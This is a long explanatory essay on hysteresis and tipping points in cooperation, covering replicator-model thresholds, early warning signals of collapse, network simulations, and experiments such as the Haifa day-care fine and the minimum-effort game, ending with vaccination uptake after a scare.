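If P = 0, the two values are 3 and 4. A cooperating population stays at full cooperation until T reaches 3, falls to one half cooperation as T rises from 3 to 4, and stays there for any larger T. Full defection is also stable at every T, so changing the temptation never moves a population from one outcome to the other, and there is no hysteresis loop.

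If P = 2, the values are 2 and 3. When T rises past 3, full cooperation collapses to a stable mix with one half cooperating. As T falls again, the threshold for returning to full cooperation drops from 100 per cent at T = 3 to one half at T = 2. At that point, the threshold equals the level of cooperation in the mix, so a slight increase in cooperation is enough for a full recovery. Below 2 the threshold stays at one half, but cooperation in the stable mix falls, reaching one third at T = 1. An authority that cut temptation quickly from 3 to 1 could therefore end up with less cooperation than it started with.

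This strange result occurs because, after the swap, T is what two cooperators earn in the degraded game, so lowering it hurts cooperators. The paper reverses the payoffs completely to avoid adding parameters, and it gives no example of a resource that behaves this way.

History also matters less in simulations where 10,000 players on a square grid interact only with their four neighbours. At P = 0 and T = 2, populations starting with little more than 10 per cent cooperators reached full cooperation, whereas with random partners they would need more than half. Once T passed about 3, cooperation dropped sharply to around 18 per cent. The runs started afresh at each value of T, so they do not trace a hysteresis loop.

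## Warning signs before cooperation collapses

In the fishing community described by Richter and colleagues, fish counts give little warning of a collapse. The speed at which people recover from small disturbances may be more informative, because this recovery becomes slower and slower as a tipping point nears, an effect called *critical slowing down*. An authority that is lowering an incentive could in principle watch for this effect and stop in time.

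### Slower recovery near the tipping point

Let y be the share of defectors, 1 − x. In the basic model, the replicator equation then becomes

dy/dt = −y(1 − y)[δ − (c − κ) − κy]

While defectors are rare, the term κy is negligible and their share decays at the rate δ − (c − κ), which is the distance between the incentive and the lower tipping point. A disturbance therefore shrinks by a factor of e in 1/[δ − (c − κ)] time units. The table uses c = 1 and κ = 0.6.

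| Incentive δ | Recovery time | Largest disturbance the population survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 50% defectors |
| 0.5 | 10 | 17% defectors |
| 0.41 | 100 | 1.7% defectors |

The last column is the recovery rate divided by κ, so slow recovery also means that a smaller shock is enough to end cooperation.

An authority can observe recovery slowing only if it holds the fine at each level long enough to see a recovery. If the fine falls by 0.001 per time unit, it goes from 0.41 to 0.4 in 10 time units, but one recovery at 0.41 takes 100 time units.

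Slow recovery can also precede a harmless change. In the boat game, where two of three people must row, the recovery time follows from the slope of g at the stable mix. The next table lists recovery times for c = 1 as the return F falls.

| Return F | Stable share of cooperators | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 100% | 10 |
| 3.03 | 100% | 100 |
| 2.5 | 88% | 9 |
| 2.3 | 76% | 12 |
| 2.26 | 71% | 24 |

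At F = 3, the share of cooperators begins to decline, but only gradually. Recovery then speeds up again, even though F is getting closer to 2.25, where cooperation actually collapses. An authority that expected a collapse at 3 might ignore the second slowdown. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists this among the known failures of warning signals, along with abrupt shifts that happen without a detectable signal beforehand.

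### One cheater in a changing network

Researchers have reported slowing recovery in laboratory yeast, in lakes and in patients before the onset of depression. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, looked for the same slowing in a simulated community of 100 players whose links keep changing. A cooperator pays a cost to give each neighbour a benefit three times as large, while a cheater pays and gives nothing. At each step, a newcomer replaces a random player. The newcomer picks a role model, favouring players with high payoffs, and copies that player's strategy. It then links to the role model with probability 0.6 and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.

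The condition that changes gradually is q rather than an incentive. Raising q adds links, which make a cooperative community richer but also help cheaters spread. Cavaliere and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each value of q from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.02. Each trial began with a network of cooperators that had evolved for 1,000 steps. They then added one cheater and waited until the cheaters had disappeared or everyone cheated.

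Cooperation survived nearly every trial over a wide range of q, then failed abruptly once q passed a threshold. When selection was weak, cooperation was most robust shortly before it began to fail. Restoring it was harder. As q fell, a single cooperator became more likely to take over a community of cheaters, but its success was never certain.

As the threshold approached, the cheater took longer to eliminate, and both the largest number of cheaters during a trial and the average number of links per player grew. Links between cooperators became less common relative to links between cooperators and cheaters.

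To see what a single observer might notice, Cavaliere and colleagues drew one trial at random for each q, stopping at the q where cooperation survived in only half of the trials, and checked how steadily each indicator moved. The average number of links gave the most consistent trend under both weak and strong selection. Under weak selection, though, it identified the risk accurately only close to the collapse, and the ratio of the two kinds of links was generally the best indicator of risk. All four indicators were more accurate under strong selection.

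These results are less useful to an authority than they look. The average number of links rises with q more or less by construction, so it measures the changing condition itself, and an authority already knows how far it has lowered its fine. In every trial that the cheaters won, Cavaliere and colleagues also set the return rate (the inverse of the elimination time) to zero and the number of cheaters to 100. Both indicators therefore partly record collapses that have already happened, whereas a real community would want a warning before the first one.

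Cooperation collapses abruptly but continuously in their simulations, and slower recovery does not prove that a tipping point exists. Most of the indicators still worked when players occasionally switched strategy at random, which made cooperation collapse and recover repeatedly. They note that telling cheaters from cooperators and following their interactions would be a daunting task in practice, and they suggest starting with bacteria.

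### Outbreaks after a long calm

A population can also stay near full cooperation even though that state is not stable. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015) studied such a case in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, with 50,000 players and 500,000 links. Linked players play a snowdrift game. At each step, the simulation picks a link at random. With probability p, one of the two players, usually the one whose strategy earns more on average, keeps the link and gets a new partner, while the other loses it. Otherwise, one of the two copies the other's strategy.

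As p rose slowly, the population went through two changes. The share of cooperators was steady at first, then began to oscillate. Before the oscillations started, the density of links between cooperators and defectors fluctuated more and more, and Kuehn and colleagues could extrapolate this growing variance to predict when they would start. The share of cooperators itself showed no clear pattern.

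At higher p the oscillations became larger and slower, until long periods of almost full cooperation alternated with sudden large outbreaks of defection. Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross had described these outbreaks in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks* (2009). Cooperation would approach 100 per cent in an infinite population, but it repeatedly collapses in a finite one.

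When full cooperation is a saddle point, the population stays nearby until a disturbance pushes it in an unstable direction. Rising variance does not warn of the resulting outbreak of defection, because no tipping point is near when it starts. Nobody can predict the disturbance, so Kuehn and colleagues try to detect the departure while it is still slow. They track the logarithm of the distance between the population's present state and earlier ones, which falls linearly over time as the population approaches the saddle point and rises linearly as it leaves. The slope of the rise is the outbreak's growth rate.

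In the game, the logarithms changed direction at about p = 0.944 and p = 0.957, near two of the outbreaks. But Kuehn and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms for this example. They did both for measles in 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966, where the signal predicted outbreaks 2.5 months ahead better than chance but was far from perfect. Short observation periods led to false alarms, and long ones led to few correct predictions.

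Even a late signal can be useful, because an authority that notices the exponential growth of defectors early can reverse it with a small increase in the fine. Suppose the authority in the basic model has lowered its fine too far, to 0.3, in a population without defectors. If 1 person in 10,000 then defects, defectors take about 46 time units to reach 1 per cent of the population, 20 more to reach 10 per cent and 9 more to reach half. To reverse the spread, the fine has to exceed 0.406 when defectors are at 1 per cent, 0.46 at 10 per cent and 0.7 at half.

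### Why watching is often not enough

Warning signs are hard to measure when nearly everyone cooperates, because there are so few defectors. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, one cooperator in 10,000 tries defecting in each time unit. The basic model then gives an average of 0.3 defectors at δ = 0.7, 1 at δ = 0.5 and 6 at δ = 0.42. Cooperation collapses at about 0.416, when only 13 people are defecting. Variance is an especially poor warning sign, because random variation is smaller when there are fewer defectors. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) notes that rising variance can fail as a warning when the noise level depends on the state of the system.

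A sudden shock also gives no warning. At δ = 0.5, cooperation collapses if newcomers who all defect make up a fifth of the population, yet a recovery time measured the day before would still have been 10. Recovery time shows how large a shock would cause cooperation to collapse, but not whether one is coming.

Small populations can also collapse by chance well above the tipping point. For 100 players at δ = 0.5, the factor in the earlier waiting-time formula is only about 2, so chance could end cooperation almost as quickly as an ordinary disturbance fades.

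Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, examined whether warning signs precede such chance collapses. They simulated 20,000 time series for each of two models, one with two stable states and one with a single stable state, and selected the series that had strayed far from their normal level. In both models, variance and autocorrelation (the similarity of successive values) tended to rise beforehand. Large excursions are rare but fast, and a run of steps in one direction looks like the slower recovery expected near a tipping point. Since the pattern also appears in the model with no second state to collapse into, it cannot be a warning of collapse. Outside influences that vary slowly can produce a similar false alarm.

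*Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) reports the argument that anyone using warning signals has to weigh the strength of the evidence against the costs and benefits of acting. If an authority uses fines, a false alarm does little harm, because it keeps the fine a little higher than necessary in a population where hardly anyone pays it. Missing a real collapse means raising the fine to 1 again. If the authority uses rewards, it has to pay nearly everybody at each false alarm.

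Machine learning may be able to extract more from the same records. Füllsack, Kapeller and colleagues (2020), in *Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation*, simulated a repeated public goods game in which players contribute less often after their payoffs fall, especially if many others are free-riding. Cooperation declines slowly and then collapses. After they removed the overall trend, autocorrelation gave no warning, but the standard deviation rose. A neural network recognised the approaching collapse, and recognised it earlier from players on the edge of the players' network than from well-connected ones. But in one of its two training sets, the examples with no approaching collapse came from simulations in which players had stopped adjusting their behaviour. The neural network may therefore have learned to tell a changing population from an unchanging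 one, which is easier than judging how close a collapse is.

Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory*, turned 10 per cent of 100 cooperators on a fixed network into defectors and trained five kinds of neural network to predict whether cooperation would recover or collapse. The inputs were the numbers of cooperators, defectors and each type of link. Under strong selection, accuracy was only about 60 per cent when the models were given the first 30 to 100 steps, and clearly better with 500 or 1,000. Under weak selection, overall accuracy was high, but mainly because most populations recovered, and the models missed many of the collapses. The game did not change during a run, so the study tests whether recovery from a shock can be predicted and gives little information about how near a tipping point is.

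### Testing with a small disturbance

An authority that deliberately disturbs a system knows when the disturbance began and how large it was, so it does not have to infer either from random variation. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* applies this idea to yeast. Yeast cells grow by using what their neighbours produce, and a population with too few cells dies out.

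In the basic model, an authority could exempt 2 per cent of the population from the fine until they defect, then end the exemption and time how long the number of defectors takes to halve.

| Incentive δ | Time for defectors to fall from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.45 | 17 |
| 0.42 | 64 |
| 0.41 | never, because cooperation collapses |

The first two tests are enough to locate the tipping point. They give rates of 0.288 and 0.090, and a straight line through these reaches zero at δ = 0.41, close to the true value of 0.4. The authority can therefore stop well before δ = 0.41, where the test itself destroys cooperation because the population can survive only 1.7 per cent defectors.

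The extrapolation works because the recovery rate in this model falls in a straight line. Near a fold, the rate falls slowly at first and then steeply, so a straight-line extrapolation would put the collapse too far away. In the boat game, tests at F = 2.9 and F = 2.5 would even suggest that cooperation was becoming safer.

The size and placement of the test group also matter. What happens to a single defector depends mostly on luck, so Cavaliere and colleagues needed thousands of trials. A test group of 200 people in a population of 10,000 gives a usable average. On a network, *Ranking the invasions of cheaters in structured populations* finds that the position of the first cheaters affects the chance of collapse, and that many links between cheaters and cooperators generally favour the cheaters. A test group whose members mostly know each other could therefore make cooperation look more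 robust than the same number of defectors scattered through the population would.

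## What people do when an incentive changes or ends

In the models, a temporary incentive has a lasting effect because each person keeps cooperating as long as enough others do. Real people may keep cooperating for other reasons. The incentive may have changed what cooperating means to them or what they know about the authority. Cooperating may have become a habit, or people may be slow to learn that the payoffs have changed. Any of these can make cooperation at a given incentive level depend on whether the incentive is rising or falling, so this difference alone does not prove that a population has two stable outcomes. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by observing later behaviour.

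| Why the effect lasts | If conditions then stay constant | If newcomers gradually replace the members | If many members switch back at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable outcomes | it lasts | it lasts, because newcomers copy the others | the rest follow |
| Changed meaning or information | it lasts | it fades, unless newcomers learn the new meaning | the rest carry on |
| Habit | it fades slowly, if at all | it fades | the rest carry on |
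| Slow learning | it fades | it fades | the rest carry on until they learn |

### Moving the cost of effort up and down

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, looked for a hysteresis loop in the laboratory. Participants played a *minimum-effort game*, in which the lowest effort in a group determines its output. They played 60 rounds in fixed groups of four, and in each round they chose high effort (6) or low effort (1.5). Each member then earned, in dollars, the group's lowest effort minus c times their own effort.

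If each of the other three members chooses high effort with probability x, high effort earns 4.5(x³ − c) more than low effort. When c is between 0 and 1, a group can therefore settle at either level. High effort earns more only if x is above the cube root of c, which is 0.79 when c = 0.5.

Romero allows for some randomness by using quantal response equilibrium. With temperature T in dollars, the equilibria satisfy

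c = x³ + (T/4.5) ln((1 − x)/x)

If T is below about 1.42, some values of c have three solutions, and a plot of x against c forms an S-shaped curve. The upper branch represents high effort, the lower branch represents low effort, and the section joining them is unstable. At T = 0.5, for example, a group that starts with high effort should keep it until the cost rises past 0.53, where the upper branch ends. A group that starts with low effort should not recover until the cost falls below 0.11, where the lower branch ends.

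In one treatment, the cost c rose from −0.05 to 1.05 and then fell back. In the other, it started at 1.05, fell to −0.05 and then rose back. Each treatment had 16 groups, and every group played three rounds at c = 0.5 in each direction.

| Order of costs | Direction at c = 0.5 | Players choosing high effort | Rounds in which all four did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | rising, first pass | 88% | 85% |
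| Low, high, low | falling, second pass | 71% | 56% |
| High, low, high | falling, first pass | 35% | 13% |
| High, low, high | rising, second pass | 72% | 69% |

The first passes fit the curve well. With the same payoffs, groups coordinated fully in 85 per cent of rounds when effort costs had started low and in 13 per cent when they had started high. In the last two rows, full coordination in the same groups rose from 13 to 69 per cent after a temporary incentive, a period of low effort costs.

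The second row fits less well. These groups had just been through costs above 1, where low effort is better whatever the others do, so they should have stayed on the lower branch as the cost fell. But they were at full effort in more than half of the rounds. The cost exceeded 1 only briefly in the middle of the session, and players could remember that their group had reached high effort before. In the models, only the current share of cooperators matters, but these players seem to have drawn on older experience too.

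Players were also slow to give up on high effort. When the cost reached 0.99, 42 of the 64 still chose it. If all four members of a group did so, each earned $0.06, compared with the $0.02 anyone could secure with low effort. If even one did not, the others lost $4.44.

The game's payoffs create two stable outcomes, but three rounds are too few to tell how long the difference at c = 0.5 would have lasted. An experimenter could test this by stopping the sweep at 0.5 and letting the groups play another fifty rounds. Groups that were only slow to learn would converge, while groups in different stable outcomes would stay apart.

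Group size can produce the same kind of history dependence. Romero describes an experiment by Weber (2006) in which groups that started small and slowly grew to 12 members could sustain high effort, while groups that started with 12 never could. The threshold share may explain the difference. In Romero's game at c = 0.5, it is 0.5 for a pair and 0.94 for a group of 12, so a large group is unlikely to get above it unaided, but a small group already above it can take in newcomers one at a time.

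### Raising a bonus and cutting it again

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, created failing teams in laboratories in Barcelona and Cleveland. The four employees of each firm chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort per round. Each employee received 200 points, minus 5 for each hour they chose, plus a bonus of B points for each hour in the firm's lowest choice.

For the first ten rounds, B was 6. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours gave up 50 points for certain and received 60 if the other three did the same. This was worthwhile only if each of the others was at least 94 per cent likely to do so. By round 10, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms.

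The bonus then rose to 8, 10 or 14 in most firms and stayed at 6 in the rest. These increases lower the required probability to 86, 79 or 71 per cent respectively. But as in the boat game, someone who makes an effort alone gains nothing, so an imitation model has no tipping point for recovery.

Yet 33 of the 48 firms that got a higher bonus had a higher minimum effort in round 20 than in round 10. Of the 38 higher-bonus firms that had been stuck at zero, 15 reached full effort by all four employees and 11 were still at zero. In firms without a higher bonus, the pause and the fresh announcement raised average individual effort from 9 to 16 hours, but this wore off within five rounds and never raised the minimum.

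Larger bonuses worked no better than smaller ones, and perhaps worse. Among firms stuck at zero, all employees reached full effort in 8 of the 14 that got a bonus of 8 or 10, compared with 7 of the 24 that got 14. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal to change together. Firms did better when more employees responded at once by raising their effort by at least 20 hours, although the relationship just missed statistical significance.

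Two standard models failed to reproduce this. Quantal response equilibrium predicted only small increases in effort, which grew with the size of the bonus. A learning model, in which players come to favour choices that paid or would have paid well, predicted a small rise that soon collapsed, even when some of the simulated players looked one round ahead. In the simulations, employees who did not raise their effort at once pulled the rest of the firm's effort back down, whereas real employees who hesitated often followed the others a round or two later.

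The third block of ten rounds tested cuts to the bonus. In firms whose bonus fell from 14 to 10, the average minimum effort went up. In the ten firms whose bonus returned to 6, the average fell sharply but stayed above its original level. Of the eight firms in this group that had raised their minimum effort above zero, two kept full effort throughout, two dipped and returned to their previous level, and four ended lower. Brandts and Cooper describe the effect of cuts as small, which is fair for the partial cut but less so for the full one.

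The best evidence for two stable outcomes comes from the firms where effort dipped. In each, at least one employee cut their effort when the bonus fell. That employee raised it again if the others held steady, but effort kept falling if another employee responded with a cut. Habit would not produce this chain reaction, because employees acting from habit would not react to their colleagues. However, the test lasted ten rounds, so it is weak evidence of what would happen over a hundred.

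Waiting longer before raising the bonus also did some harm. After twenty rounds at the low bonus, employees who tried a higher effort gave up sooner when the others did not follow. The difference was modest and significant only in the less cautious of two statistical tests. Information about other employees' effort mattered more than the delay. In this experiment, everyone could see all four effort levels after each round. Brandts and Cooper report that in a related experiment, recovery was much less likely when employees saw only the lowest.

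### How much of the past is cause

A group with a bad record may do badly because of the record itself or because of the people who produced it. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2009) separated the two by using chance to determine the record. Seven players each chose between a safe option worth $3 and a risky one worth $5 if most players took it and $1 otherwise. After two rounds, some of them played a final round in groups of three.

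In one treatment, four of the seven players were computers that all made the same randomly chosen choice, and the people knew this. The computers formed the majority for the first two rounds and then left. After a good start, all nine groups of three people coordinated on the better outcome. After a bad start, seven of ten groups did, so the success rate was 30 percentage points lower.

In the other treatment, all players were human. All six groups of three drawn from groups of seven with a good record did well, and all six drawn from groups of seven with a bad record did badly. Here the record appears to explain the entire difference of 100 percentage points in the share of groups that did well.

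Al-Ubaydli attributes part of the gap to attitudes to risk. In a separate test with lotteries, people who had taken the risky option in the first round were on average more willing to gamble. Cautious people would produce a bad record and then stay cautious. The gap also arises because the three remaining players can learn about each other from a record written by people, but not from one written by computers. The effect of an ordinary precedent is probably between 30 and 100 points.

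The role of risk attitudes is also in doubt. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) paid people in a way that in theory makes them indifferent to risk, and this did not change how often they chose the cooperative option in stag hunts. Al-Ubaydli's lottery test may instead have measured a related trait, such as optimism about other people.

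Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with 970 participants to test whether the size of the cooperative basin of attraction predicts behaviour. Cooperation was more common in games with a larger basin, and the relationship was stronger by the eighth round, when players had some experience. Most people cooperated in the two games where the basin covered more than half of the range.

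Basin size predicted cooperation only loosely in games with a basin between 0.1 and 0.5, where the share of cooperators in round 8 ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Even sessions with a smaller cooperative basin sometimes reached perfect cooperation, while others ended with none. Some of this variation comes from differences in design, since people cooperated more when they were likely to meet the same partner again. In a new experiment, participants played sixteen such games at once and cooperated less in those with medium-sized basins than people had in the older experiments.

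An authority that calculates the threshold before withdrawing a fine learns the odds for an average group, but much less about the particular group it is fining. Knowing what that group is currently doing is more useful.

### Norms that most people want to leave

Brandts and Cooper changed the incentive in one step, whereas Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, changed it gradually, as generational change or new information might. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, usually of 20 people, who met in random pairs and chose "blue" or "green". At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm in every society. Then people's preferences switched one by one, at a publicly known rate, until everyone earned more from green.

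Two people who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society used the other colour. The first to leave blue therefore paid the most. If b is the gain from using one's preferred colour and p the highest penalty, the two colours do equally well when the share of green is

0.5 − 0.5b/p

This is the basic model's threshold share when the cost is p − b and the feedback strength is 2p. If b is smaller than p, the threshold is above zero, and a population of blue users would stay with blue in the basic model.

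Andreoni and colleagues add a reason to go first, which is each person's belief γ about how many rounds their own switch would save the society on its way to green. A person switches when the share of green reaches 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. If γ is large enough, this value is negative and the person is willing to start alone. They estimate that γ averages 1.73 across people, with a standard deviation of 1.91. These figures imply that about 55 per cent of those who prefer green would go first at a threshold share of 30 per cent, and about 1 per cent would at a threshold of 43 per cent.

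The model predicts that societies with a threshold below about 35 per cent will change their norm and that those above it will stay trapped. This was right for 23 of 24 societies; the exception had a threshold of 23 per cent but kept its old norm. The fixed thresholds in these tests were 23, 30 and 43 per cent, so the experiment locates the dividing line only roughly. The results show that people can leave a norm long before it loses stability in the basic model. A gain of 40 per cent of the penalty was enough, whereas purely imitative players would have needed 100 per cent.

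In one condition, participants set the penalty themselves. They set it so high that the threshold averaged 40 per cent, and five of six societies never changed. The penalty also rose over time. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people wanted to avoid the costs of a transition, and found that people were especially likely to raise the penalty after a costly mismatch of their own. A community that enforces its own norms may therefore make them harder to abandon when its members begin to disagree.

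All other conditions kept the threshold at 43 per cent, where no society changed without help.

| Policy | Societies that changed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 | |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 5 of 6 | people expressed which colour they preferred |
| Public information | 4 of 6 | people learned what members of other societies preferred at each stage |
| Smaller societies | 3 of 6 | each switch counted for more, but the transition took longest and earnings were lowest |
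| Reward for the four earliest leaders | 3 of 6 | a group of leaders formed every time, but often nobody followed |
| Instant feedback | 1 of 6 | people tried to start a change less often, because they saw at once that most others had not moved |

The poll gives the best evidence for choosing between the rival explanations. It changed no payoff and could not have broken a habit, yet five of six societies abandoned the old norm. People had stayed with blue because they expected others to stay, as the threshold model assumes. The reward for leaders had a different weakness, since it paid people who were already nearly willing to go first but not those who had to go second. Most instigators earned less than they would have if everybody had always chosen blue. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform.

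The experiment shows how a norm can persist after most people want to leave it, but it does not trace a hysteresis loop, because preferences only moved towards green.

### A fine that made things worse

In these experiments, the payoffs guaranteed two stable outcomes. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer stable outcomes from behaviour, and the best-known lasting effect of a temporary fine was the opposite of what was intended. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child who was collected late. In weeks 5 to 16, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was less than the price of an hour's babysitting, and the monthly fee was 1,400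 shekels. The other four centres had no fine.

The table gives the average number of late collections per centre and week, calculated from their weekly data.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–8, fine begins | Weeks 13–16, fine still in place | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

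Lateness more than doubled under the fine, rising in all six centres, and stayed at that level when the fine ended. This differs from the hysteresis loops in the earlier sections. In those models, a fine on defectors always raises the relative payoff of cooperating, so it can fail to move a population but cannot push it towards defection. Something else must have changed when the fine began.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer three accounts of what that was. In the first, the fine gave parents information. The contract said nothing about lateness, so parents had reason to fear that a severe owner might, for instance, exclude their child if they overdid it. An owner who merely charges 10 shekels looks mild, and she still looks mild after dropping the charge. (The inference was reasonable but wrong, because the researchers had chosen which centres would impose the fine.)

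In the second account, the centres had two stable outcomes, one punctual and one late, and the fine may have moved them from the first to the second. A teacher who already has to wait for several children loses little when one more parent is late, so parents feel less inconsiderate about being late when others are late too. This can explain why lateness persisted, but not why it started, unless the fine also weakened parents' reluctance to impose on the teacher.

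In the third account, the fine changed what arriving late meant. Before the fine, the teacher was doing parents a favour, which they should not abuse. Afterwards she was selling a service, and parents could buy as much as they wanted. To explain why lateness did not fall after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They support the idea with another experiment, in which people who earned a tiny sum for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who heard no mention of payment per answer.

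Slow learning is a less likely explanation. Parents took only a few weeks to adjust to the fine, as Gneezy and Rustichini point out, so four weeks without it should have been enough for late pick-ups to fall at least somewhat. Habit is harder to rule out, since parents may have rearranged their working days around a later pick-up.

The centres' records could have helped to decide between the other explanations, because staff routinely wrote down the names of late parents. If the centres had two stable outcomes, a parent should be late more often when many others have recently been late. If the fine had revealed that the owner was mild, what other parents did would matter little, but a warning from the owner that she might exclude children would make parents punctual again. Families who enrolled after the fine ended and knew nothing of it would provide another test. They would be punctual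 if the fine had changed behaviour by revealing the owner's mildness, but would copy the other parents if the centres had two stable outcomes.

Fines do not always have this effect. In Bravo and Squazzoni's experiment, a small fine raised contributions. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention American day-care centres that announce a high charge, proportional to the delay, at the start of the year and seem to have few late parents. Such a charge also avoids the change of meaning, because it is part of the contract from the beginning.

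### Vaccination after a scare

In vaccination, the biology may produce two stable outcomes. Chen and Fu (2019), in *Imperfect vaccine and hysteresis*, found that when a vaccine's efficacy is below a certain level, a population can have several stable levels of uptake, and uptake then follows different paths as the perceived cost of vaccination rises and falls. They suggest this helps explain why uptake recovers slowly after people lose confidence in a vaccine.

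The follow-up paper *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) sets out the model in detail. At the start of each season, people decide whether to get vaccinated. After the epidemic that follows, they compare their results with other people's and sometimes copy those people. In one example, an infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody were protected, and the vaccine lowers the rate of infection by 40 per cent. The epidemic equations give the following risks of infection over a season.

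| | If nobody else is vaccinated | If everybody else is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the vaccine | 89.3% | 76.7% |
| Risk with the vaccine | 73.8% | 58.3% |
| Benefit of the vaccine, in percentage points | 15.5 | 18.4 |

The vaccine is weak, so it protects people better when others have it too and the epidemic is smaller. The basic model has the same positive feedback. If a vaccination is 17 per cent as burdensome as an infection, universal uptake and no uptake are both stable. With a perfect vaccine the feedback would be negative, because vaccinated people would be safe anyway and rising uptake would lower the risk to everyone else, giving them less reason to get vaccinated.

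The range of costs with two stable outcomes in this example is only about three percentage points wide. Chen and Fu found that hysteresis is more likely if people interact only with their neighbours. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, a minority of 2 per cent who always perceived a higher cost of vaccination made the collapse in uptake far more sensitive to changes in cost and effectiveness.

The real case compared with the model is whooping cough vaccination in England and Wales. After worries about the vaccine's safety and efficacy, uptake fell to 30 per cent in 1978 and did not reach 91 per cent until 1992. Two stable outcomes could explain this delay, but so could a fear that faded slowly. In that case, uptake would have followed the perceived risk of the vaccine, without hysteresis.

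The long delay makes individual habit an unlikely cause, because most of the parents deciding whether to vaccinate a baby in 1992 were not the ones who had decided in 1978. Whatever kept uptake low must have passed from one set of parents to the next, through imitation or through a lasting fear of the vaccine. Yearly surveys of how dangerous parents think a vaccine is, repeated through a scare and the recovery, could distinguish the two. If uptake at the same level of perceived danger is lower during the recovery than it was during the decline, that supports hysteresis. If it is the same, the delay came from the slow return of confidence.
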